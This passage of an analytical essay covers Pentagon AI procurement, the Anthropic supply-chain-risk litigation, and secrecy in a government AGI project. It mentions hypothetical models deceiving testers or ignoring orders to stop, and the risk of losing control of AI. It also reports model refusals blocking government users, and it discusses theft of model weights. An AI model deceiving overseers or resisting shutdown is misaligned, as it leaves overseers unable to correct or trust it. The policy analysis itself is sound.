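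Commentators disagree about how much the memorandum changed, but they can both be right because they compare it with different earlier policies. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) compares it with the Biden-era policy it replaced and describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. Klare compares it with the free hand the administration gave AI companies in Trump's own first year and sees a more cautious administration.

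### From office work to classified networks

The most widely used military AI is for ordinary office work. The Pentagon launched the GenAI.mil portal in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, then added models from xAI. It added ChatGPT in early February 2026, more than three years after OpenAI released it to the public. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the portal gained 1.3 million users in five months and that they created hundreds of thousands of AI agents. The Air Force, Space Force, Navy and Marine Corps have adopted the portal.

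Uses that are more specifically military have followed quickly. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX to put advanced AI on its classified networks. These networks are at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's labels for systems that handle secret and more sensitive information. The stated aims are to combine data, understand what is happening in a conflict and support decisions. Edwards adds that the department wants to avoid depending on any one supplier. The Agent Network project has a more direct combat role. The CDAO, as the Pentagon's AI office was then called, planned to deploy the first agents for targeting within the project's first year.

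The military gets models later than the public does, but it moves them into combat roles soon after they arrive. This supports the prediction that a defense agency would put military uses among its first priorities. It does not show that civilians had to wait, since they already had the models.

The Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, 2026, as part of the government's switch to that term. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) quotes the office's head, Cameron Stanley, as saying it would use "sovereign Super Intelligence to ensure decisive military superiority across every domain". The office's existing programs and partnerships continue unchanged, so the more ambitious-sounding name is not evidence that the Pentagon has started to design its own advanced models.

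### What the Pentagon asks of model design

Some of Hegseth's orders concern how models behave. He told the AI office to create tests of "model objectivity" within 90 days and to make the results a main criterion for purchases. He also told the department to avoid models with ideological "tuning" that he thinks makes their answers less truthful. He wanted contracts to allow "any lawful use", so a developer that trains its model to refuse certain military requests may have to change the training as well as the contract. The strategy's preference for systems with replaceable parts affects design less, since it mainly lets the Pentagon swap one company's model for another's.

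A company can usually meet such demands with a little extra training at the end, without changing the expensive general training before it. It can also give the changed version only to the government. Google and xAI supply GenAI.mil with products called Gemini for Government and xAI for Government, though we can't tell from the names how much these differ from the public versions. If a company preferred to maintain a single version, a military requirement could also change the version civilians use.

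In NSPM-11, the White House told agencies to start with commercial or open-source AI and to customize or build their own only where security or the mission requires it. As long as they do so, the market will have more influence over design than the Pentagon does. But the memorandum also called for a plan to add computing power, due in early September 2026. The plan was to include high-security AI facilities and a range for testing national security uses, and it depends on money from Congress. With enough money, the agencies could train their own large models and make the design choices that companies make now.

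### Evidence that could settle the question

The most useful evidence would be how a project divided its computing power. A project could give 90 percent of its chips to general training and 10 percent to military tasks and produce a model that suited civilians well. If military work took half the chips after general training, uses in medicine and education would probably fall behind. The trend in the military's share would matter as much as its size in any one year. In 1962 the integrated circuit looked like an entirely military product, but six years later civilians bought most of the output.

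Staff are harder to count but may matter more, because a project can buy chips faster than it can train good researchers. The tasks researchers use to decide whether a new model is better than the last one would be more informative than their job titles, since someone who improves a model's programming helps with both hospital software and hacking. People tend to improve what they measure, so a project that graded its models mainly on military planning would get models that are better at military planning.

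None of this would prove much without a comparison to commercial developers. They already train their models heavily on programming because customers pay for it, and the same skill helps a model find security flaws. A defense project that produced a model excellent at hacking might only have done what those companies were doing anyway. To attribute the project's choices to its military customer, we would need to show that they differed from those of companies with similar chips, and that the difference lasted into the civilian versions.

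The public has little of this information and has recently been getting less. The January strategy and NSPM-11 both provide for classified annexes. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the Super Intelligence Office's website now names only Stanley and his deputy, though earlier versions listed other officials. In late November the Pentagon would not confirm who was in charge of Maven, the Palantir command platform. Congress could ask for totals that reveal few secrets, such as the number of chip-hours and engineers assigned to each broad purpose. It could also ask how many months passed between each model's first military use and its first civilian use. This number would be negative for the commercial models the Pentagon buys today, because civilians used them first.

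## Can a builder refuse its military customer?

A military customer has less influence over a builder that can turn it down. Anthropic refused its military customer in February 2026, and the lawsuits that followed revealed much of the negotiation. Anthropic owned its models, had plenty of other customers and could afford to sue, so few builders will be in a better position to refuse.

### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

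The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists the undisputed facts. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a version for national security work, from March 2025. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

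Anthropic limits Claude by training it to decline certain tasks, running software that monitors for harmful requests, and requiring customers to agree to a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the monitoring software could only record risk scores, which Anthropic could not see. Anthropic also could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and it had no technical means to enforce the usage policy, which was only a promise in a contract.

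The Pentagon's version of the policy was looser than the commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude could identify a target, decide that it met the conditions for an attack, and launch the strike.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and make Claude available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Under such a clause the law is the only limit on what the military may do with a model. For example, if an agency can legally buy Americans' location records from data brokers,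 the developer cannot stop it from using the model to sort through them.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. For three months, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other federal agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

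Presidents have mostly used the act to give defense orders priority, but Hegseth proposed using it to change the terms of sale. That might have worked to override the usage policy, because the Pentagon already had the model and only the contract limited how it could be used. Using the act against limits inside the model would have been a bigger step, since Anthropic's engineers would have had to retrain Claude to do things the company thought it should not do. The Pentagon chose the other penalty, so neither court had to decide whether the act reaches that far.

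Amodei refused in public on February 26. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". On March 3 he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon was still seeking a deal the following morning, when Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

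### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth's supporters argue that decisions about war belong to people the public can hold accountable. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut off the money, but nobody elected Amodei. In their view, a company that forbids what Congress permits and the president orders has overruled both. Joel Thayer made this argument for the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the appeal. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but not that it may become "embedded in military systems while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

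Military planners also need to know in advance what their equipment will do. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identify this as the January 3 operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use, and Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Even so, a commander would not want to have to clear up a misunderstanding with a supplier during a raid.

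In February the Pentagon's spokesman publicly denied that it wanted either of the disputed uses, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that work without human involvement. If that is true, the immediate disagreement was small. The Pentagon was objecting to needing a vendor's permission at all, because a vendor that can prohibit these two uses could later prohibit others. With several vendors, the military would also have to track different prohibitions for each model.

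### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic accepted more of the Pentagon's position than their public quarrel suggested. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), it agrees that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor, and Anthropic later promised to supply its models at nominal cost during the transition. The Justice Department told the appeals court that the company "has no right to contract with the Department", according to MLex's *Anthropic won't be irreparably harmed by risk designation, US government says* (2026). Anthropic had not claimed that right, but objected to a penalty that went well beyond losing the contract.

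Amodei told Michael that the restrictions came from what Anthropic knew about how its models behave and fail. He did not believe Claude could yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and a mistake could have very grave consequences. In surveillance, Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic also thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address".

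The argument about weapons is stronger. A manufacturer that warns the Air Force that a missile fails in cold weather is not claiming a veto over the war, and Amodei's warning was similar. The Pentagon can check such a warning, since it tests each new Claude model before approving it. The warning could also become outdated once a better model passed the tests.

The surveillance argument is partly about what the law should be, which Congress normally decides, so the Pentagon's complaint about unelected executives is a serious one here. But Congress may take years to act, and until it does, an "any lawful use" clause leaves the decision to the agency that wants to do the surveillance and to that agency's lawyers. Besides its technical arguments, Anthropic said that dropping the limits would contradict its values and its founders' purpose in starting the company.

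### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged Hegseth's two designations in separate lawsuits because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, sole authority over challenges under the newer law. The company challenged the other designation in California, along with Trump's and Hegseth's public orders.

| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
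| Law | Section 3252, which began as a 2010 measure | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk, under that law | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to a system | Sabotage it or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
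| Notice to Anthropic | Unlawfully late | Late, but Anthropic got a fair hearing afterwards |
| Outcome | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael. He had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during combat. By the time Lin ruled, the government had retreated from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Its only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was a loss of "trust", which it attributed partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

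Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. She did not think officials had behaved as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had talked of using the Defense Production Act, which would have implied that Claude was essential to national security, and Michael had kept negotiating. In April, according to news reports in the record, the NSA and NASA began using Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. Lin also found that section 3252 gave Hegseth no power to order military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. She repeated that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from someone else.

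The D.C. Circuit's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law much more broadly. They took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to grant it, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. Under these definitions, a company that trains its model to decline a task manipulates the product to deny its function. The company's reasons don't matter, because the majority said the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

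In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas wrote that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had looked at one such case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

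The majority also answered the finding that Anthropic cannot touch a model after delivery, reasoning that the Pentagon will want new models and Anthropic trains each of them. At the hearing, Katsas said that AI "three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today", as reported in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). This is a fair point about any separate builder, whose influence lies mostly in the next model. It is less clear that the Pentagon needed to exclude the company to address that influence. The Pentagon's own testing would probably catch a model that openly refused orders, though perhaps not one with a subtle bias.

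Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She pointed out that "manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions, and she thought it should mean something similarly deceptive. A contractor that openly states and enforces its limits is not being deceptive. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The dissent seems closer to what people usually mean by a supply chain risk. The majority's best textual point is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, when it could have copied the word "adversary" from an older law.

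Both courts could be right about the statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. Their views on motive are harder to reconcile, because both designations came from the same decision on the same day. The courts differed partly because Lin was also judging Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which are difficult to explain as ordinary purchasing decisions. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only one designation and gave the Pentagon more deference on national security.

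Neither ruling is likely to be the last. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, with no settlement.

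### What the refusal cost

Anthropic was able to refuse, explain itself in public and get a hearing from independent judges. One court found that the government had broken the law. None of this got the contract back, and most of the harm came before either court made a final ruling.

Federal agencies began to stop using Claude within hours of Trump's order. The Treasury and State departments dropped it, and the agency that maintains the nuclear stockpile told its teams to pause work that used it. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk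 quotes the court as weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war.

The designation can also affect customers who have no objection to Anthropic. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that government contractors assess whether to stop using the company's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A manufacturer with a few defense contracts may find it easier to drop Claude everywhere than to prove that no engineer used it on those contracts.

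The Pentagon had other suppliers. OpenAI announced an agreement hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, and by May eight companies had agreed to put AI on its classified networks. Hegseth had made the "any lawful use" clause mandatory in January, so these companies presumably accepted it, though their contracts may include other protections. OpenAI's agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. He was not a neutral judge, because he had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but only in a personal capacity.

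Anthropic's refusal therefore kept Claude out of two uses without preventing either. A company that refuses alone loses the contract, and the military can ask another company. A joint refusal by all the leading developers would be much harder to work around, but agreeing to one might break antitrust law.

### NSPM-11's rules for vendors

In June, while both lawsuits were pending, the White House issued NSPM-11, its memorandum on AI in defense and intelligence agencies. Two of its rules concern the kind of vendor behavior Michael had warned about. A vendor may not disable or alter an AI system without the government's approval, and an agency may end a contract because of a vendor's pattern of conduct.

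The ban on disabling or altering a system would have changed little for Claude Gov, since Anthropic had no way to access a deployed model. It matters more for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, where the developer could change its behavior overnight. The Pentagon has a reasonable case here, because soldiers should not discover during a battle that a vendor has updated their software, even if the update is an improvement.

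The rule about a pattern of conduct leaves more to an agency's judgment, because a pattern can consist of acts that are each allowed under the contract. For example, an executive might ask a contractor how the military used a model, the company might propose an exception, and its chief executive might give a critical interview. Michael's memorandum described much the same sequence as an escalating risk. An agency may have good reasons to leave a supplier it no longer trusts, but a company that knows this rule may stop asking questions, including whether its model is working properly.

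These rules give a builder fewer chances to refuse. The builder gives up its own limits when it signs a contract with the "any lawful use" clause, and NSPM-11 stops it from imposing new ones after delivery. It can still train a model to decline certain tasks before delivery, but the D.C. Circuit has held that such training can make a company a supply chain risk. The safest way left to refuse is not to sell to the military at all, though the threat of the Defense Production Act makes even that option somewhat uncertain.

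### Who could refuse inside a state project?

A single government project would have no independent company like Anthropic to refuse the military. The builder would be a government agency, or a group of contractors with one customer for their most important work. An agency has no free-speech rights to assert against the president and generally cannot sue another part of the executive branch. If the builder and the military user both belonged to the Pentagon, the defense secretary could quickly settle any dispute between them.

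A civilian builder could hold out a little longer, because an energy secretary who thought a model was unfit for choosing targets could keep it from the Pentagon until the president decided. David Lilienthal did something similar with the atomic bomb in 1948, and it worked only because Truman agreed with him. The D.C. Circuit's majority would probably find it entirely proper for the president to decide, since it wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks of AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

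Individual researchers would have less legal protection than Anthropic did. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. Whistleblower laws protect people who report some kinds of danger or lawbreaking, but they do not stop the military from using the model. Soldiers must refuse unlawful orders, but that duty does not cover a lawful use that the model cannot perform reliably. The model's own refusals would not prevent such a use either, because the sponsor would decide how to train it.

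Unlike Anthropic, the project's researchers would be hard for the government to replace, which would give them leverage. Hegseth could point to other vendors, but a government that had gathered the country's best AI researchers into one project would have no alternative if many of them stopped work together. But the researchers would have to know what the military planned to do with the model, and compartmentalization could keep that from them, as it did on the Manhattan Project.

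Congress could provide for refusals in advance. It could ban particular kinds of surveillance, which would then fall outside "any lawful use." This would also meet the Pentagon's objection, because elected officials would have set the limit. For weapons, Congress could require the builder's technical director to certify that a model is reliable enough for a given use before the military may rely on it. The director could then refuse on grounds of reliability, which the builder understands better than its customer, without claiming authority over military policy.

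## How much secrecy the project needs and what secrecy can hide

Researchers can refuse to help with a military use only if they know about it, and a government AGI project would have good reasons to tell them little. Foreign spies would want almost everything it produced. Even Hadshar and Davidson, who prefer having several companies build AGI to a single project, want the companies' model weights well guarded. People disagree mostly about what else to hide and from whom.

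### Weights, methods, abilities and uses

A project could keep four kinds of information secret, each of which shuts out different people.

| What is secret | What secrecy protects | Who loses sight of it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | A finished model that a thief could run at once | Outside researchers who want to study the model's inner workings |
| The training methods | The know-how for building the next model | Scientists who might find mistakes in the methods or reuse the good ones |
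| The system's abilities | Surprise in a conflict, and dangerous techniques the system has found | The public, most of Congress, and anyone whose computers it could break into |
| Its uses | Military and intelligence operations | Courts, the people affected, and often the builder |

Keeping the weights secret limits outside scrutiny the least, because a lab can still let testers question the model and can still publish the results. Hiding the system's abilities limits scrutiny much more, because nobody can ask for a test of a system they have never heard of.

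The military has reason to keep its uses of an AI system secret, since an enemy who learns that the system is reading its radio traffic may stop using the radio. But this secrecy also makes it harder for the developer to learn how its model fails, which it does by watching people use it. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude Gov, so it depended on the Pentagon to report any failures.

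A project could guard its weights as closely as a warhead and still announce every month what its best model can do. But in a classified building, the same people would work on all four kinds of secret, and classifying everything is easier than deciding what needs to be classified.

### What a thief would get

For the standard study of how to protect model weights, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 specialists from AI companies, the security industry and national security agencies. The study focused on weights because they are the product of all the expensive work that goes into a model. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, but RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief would pay only the running cost and could use the model without the developer monitoring its use. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that a thief could also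 widely distribute a version without safeguards. If a model could help someone design a pathogen, one theft might be enough to spread that ability around the world.

RAND sorts defenses into five levels by the attackers they could probably stop. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) briefly defines the levels.

| Security level | What the defenses could probably stop |
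|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort or choosing targets at random |
| SL3 | Cybercrime gangs and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber powers |
| SL5 | Most of those powers' top-priority operations |

The size of the weights helps the defender. If a model takes up two terabytes and the lab limits its outgoing connection to one megabyte per second, copying the model out would take about 23 days, which gives security staff time to notice. But attackers have other routes. The RAND study found 38 distinct ones, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a co-author's company.

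The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. Models have leaked, however, and RAND points to a Meta model that appeared online in 2023 and a Mistral model that leaked about a year later. The absence of confirmed thefts is weak evidence of good security, since a competent spy leaves no sign and a company that discovered a theft might not disclose it.

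SL5 would probably involve the intelligence agencies in securing the building. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) cites the agencies' specifications for rooms that hold their most sensitive material, and an NSA specification for enclosures that block radio signals. The project could adopt these physical protections without hiding what the model can do.

### Methods are harder to guard

A good training method can be more valuable than a model, because whoever has it can reuse it to train the next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work to methods. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a gain of roughly threefold a year. A thief would still need chips and engineers to use a stolen method.

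Experts at a RAND workshop thought some of the most important ideas in AI were compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The main defense for methods is therefore compartmentalization, as it was on the Manhattan Project. At the strictest level, researchers would work only at approved sites, might live there, and would face travel restrictions. Nobody could belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that compartmentalization suits AI research badly, since researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The experts mostly agreed that strong security was necessary and had serious drawbacks, but they did not agree on whether the benefits outweighed them.

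Secrecy can also make AI less safe. One of RAND's examples of a valuable method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. It made models more useful and easier to steer. Its inventors published it in 2017, and other labs adopted it. A secret project that made a similar discovery today would keep it from rivals, who might then build a less controllable system. If that system escaped, the project's own country would suffer too.

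### Kokotajlo's argument against secret training

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks secrecy makes the two worst outcomes more likely. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he expects the developers of AGI to keep it secret for months by default while they use it to speed up their own research.

He argues that the project could lose control of the AI because, during those months, perhaps a few dozen people would have to decide whether the system was trustworthy. They would be in a hurry, and their managers would decide which of their worries to take seriously. Most of the world's experts on AI safety would work elsewhere and would not know about the tests, so they could not point out mistakes in them.

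He also argues that secrecy would give power to a few executives and officials, who would learn what the system could do before anyone else did. They could ask it how to win an election, outmaneuver a regulator or get rid of a rival, and nobody outside would know there was anything to object to. In a defense project, this group would include the first user, who would already have plans for the system.

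Kokotajlo used to worry that announcing each advance would make rivals race harder. He now expects them to race about as hard as they can anyway, and he expects the Chinese government to learn of the advances even if the American public doesn't. The Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project while most of Congress was still unaware of it.

One argument for secrecy is that an announcement can help a rival even if it contains no technical details, as the Franck committee warned about the bomb in 1945. News that the United States was a month from superintelligence might also persuade China to sabotage the project. American competitors are presumably worse at spying than the Soviet Union was, so they would learn things from an announcement that they could not have found out themselves.

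These are good objections to publishing methods, and sometimes dates, but weaker objections to releasing safety results. A project could tell outside scientists that its model had deceived its testers in 3 percent of trials, and how the testers had measured this, without revealing how to build the model. The scientists would still need some access to the model to do more than check the reasoning.

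### What the government can classify

Most US classification follows Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. To classify information, an authorized official must decide that its disclosure could damage national security and be able to describe the damage. Top Secret is for "exceptionally grave damage", Secret for serious damage and Confidential for lesser damage. The order applies only to information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it.

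A private lab's research therefore normally falls outside the classification order, however useful it might be to an enemy. The same research would be covered as soon as a government project began, because the lab would be producing it for the government. If the government nationalized AI development, it could classify most of the field's leading work without a new secrecy law.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set a stricter rule for nuclear weapons. It created a category called Restricted Data, which covers information about their design, manufacture and use. This information is "born secret", meaning it is secret from its creation unless an official decides to release it. The government has long held that this applies even to private citizens who work out a design themselves. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from printing an article on the hydrogen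 bomb. It dropped the case after another publication printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional.

No comparable law covers AI. The Commerce Department issued a rule in January 2025 to control exports of the most advanced unpublished model weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep patent applications secret, even for private work. In 1978, at the NSA's request, the government imposed a secrecy order on George Davida, a Wisconsin computer scientist who had designed a cipher device, but withdrew it within months after protests. An AI system that produced a workable nuclear bomb design would presumably create Restricted Data, whoever owned the system. If Congress applied the same rule to AGI itself, every safety finding would start out secret, and someone would have to justify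 releasing it.

The 2009 order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, or to prevent embarrassment. People with authorized access may challenge a classification decision they think is improper. Outsiders can ask for a review of a document only if they know or guess that it exists.

### General Groves's compartments

General Groves wrote in his memoirs that compartmentalization was "the very heart of security". He also thought it kept scientists from getting distracted by one another's problems.

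The physicist Richard Feynman described what this did to safety at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium for the bomb. Most people there did not know how a bomb worked. The Army had told a few of them roughly how much uranium a bomb took, and they assumed that smaller amounts were safe. Then Emilio Segrè, a physicist from Los Alamos, visited and saw workers moving uranium dissolved in water. Water slows neutrons, which makes them much more likely to split uranium atoms, so a far smaller amount of uranium can start a chain reaction. The reaction would not have exploded like a bomb, but its radiation could have killed everyone nearby.

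Los Alamos calculated safe limits and sent Feynman to Oak Ridge to explain them. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, told him that if the Army objected, he should say Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff there understood the danger. The Army gave way, and the engineers changed their designs. The hazard was real, though this account comes from Feynman, a practiced storyteller, who told it about 30 years later.

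At Oak Ridge, the rules separated the people who handled the uranium from the people who understood the physics, so the danger went unrecognized without anyone hiding it. An AGI project could easily repeat this. A technician setting up a test network may leave an internet connection open if nobody has told them that the model can break into computers.

Groves also had reason to limit what scientists told each other. Oppenheimer insisted on freer discussion within Los Alamos, which helped the scientists solve problems quickly, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

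Hastings-Woodhouse suggests ways for warnings to move through a secret project without opening it to everyone. She would give technical staff a formal dissent channel that has to resolve complaints, not just record them, and a representative who speaks for dissenters so they can stay anonymous. For emergencies, she points to CRITIC, a system the government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. As of 1979, any official could write a CRITIC message, but only the NSA could forward it to its final recipients. If an AGI project also gave one office control of the channel, that office should probably not be one that wants to use the model.

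### The radiation experiments

In 1994 President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to examine what the government had done to people in nuclear research. The committee reported in October 1995. In one of its best-known cases, doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium between 1945 and 1947 to learn how quickly the body gets rid of it, so that they could set safe limits for workers. Almost none of the patients knew what they were getting.

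The committee found an April 1947 memorandum in which Colonel O. G. Haywood of the Atomic Energy Commission gave instructions to withhold any documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits" and to mark them Secret. He did not claim that an enemy could use them. The committee concluded that officials had kept some information from the public because they feared embarrassment, lawsuits, and a public outcry that would endanger their programs.

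The committee also found secrecy that served a real military purpose. In December 1949 the Hanford plutonium plant in Washington State deliberately released radioactive iodine in an experiment called the Green Run. The Air Force wanted to improve its methods for detecting Soviet plutonium plants, and knowing how well those methods worked would have been useful to the Soviet Union. People who lived downwind did not learn of the release until 1986, long after the military reason for secrecy had expired. Most of the several thousand experiments the committee counted used small tracer doses that were unlikely to harm anyone.

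Since 1972, orders on classification have barred officials from using secrecy to prevent embarrassment, so Haywood's memorandum would break the rules today. But an official rarely has to write down such a motive. Suppose a test shows that a project's model sometimes ignores orders to stop. The result would help an enemy exploit the weakness, and it would also embarrass the project's director. The director could classify the result to keep it from the enemy and avoid the embarrassment as well. An outside reader who had seen the result might be able to tell whether the motive was security or embarrassment, but few others could.

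### Deciding whether to keep a software flaw

The government already has a procedure for secrets that protect the country in one way and endanger it in another. When an agency finds a software flaw that the manufacturer does not know about, officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to report the flaw so that it can be fixed, or keep it secret and use it to break into foreign computers. The White House published the rules for this process in November 2017.

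The agency submits the flaw to a secretariat, which alerts other agencies, and those with an interest have five business days to respond. If they cannot agree, an Equities Review Board votes, and an agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council. Ten departments and agencies have seats on the board. Commerce, Treasury and Energy have reasons to want flaws fixed, while the CIA exploits them. The Defense Department's representation includes Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, and the NSA, which also runs the secretariat.

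The agencies that use software flaws know the most about them, so excluding those agencies would make decisions about disclosure worse. It is harder to tell whether the reviews let them keep too many flaws secret. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that went through its own review. The intelligence director's office later reported that agencies had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but not how many they had kept. A percentage would not settle the question anyway, because one flaw in Windows can matter more than a hundred in obscure programs.

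The NSA reportedly kept one such Windows flaw secret for more than five years. After hackers stole its tool for exploiting the flaw, Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. In May, attackers used the tool to spread the WannaCry malware to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Many of those computers did not have the fix installed, and British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments.

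The procedure handles flaws one at a time and gives busy officials days to think about each. An AGI that found thousands of flaws in a week would overwhelm it. Officials would have to set general rules in advance or let another AI system make most of the decisions. The agency that owned the AGI would be well placed to write those rules.

### The NSA's request to pause cryptography research

In late 2026 the government had to make a similar choice about mathematics. Cryptography keeps bank transfers, passwords and private messages secret, and AI models had become good at attacking it. In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) made two attacks public, one on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and one on a simplified version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green,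 whom Willison (2026) quotes, thought AI could not have acquired this skill at a better time. The world is replacing its older ciphers, and public attacks help people decide which new ones to trust.

The labs were less open about other findings. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that they talked privately with the Trump administration in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The labs had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

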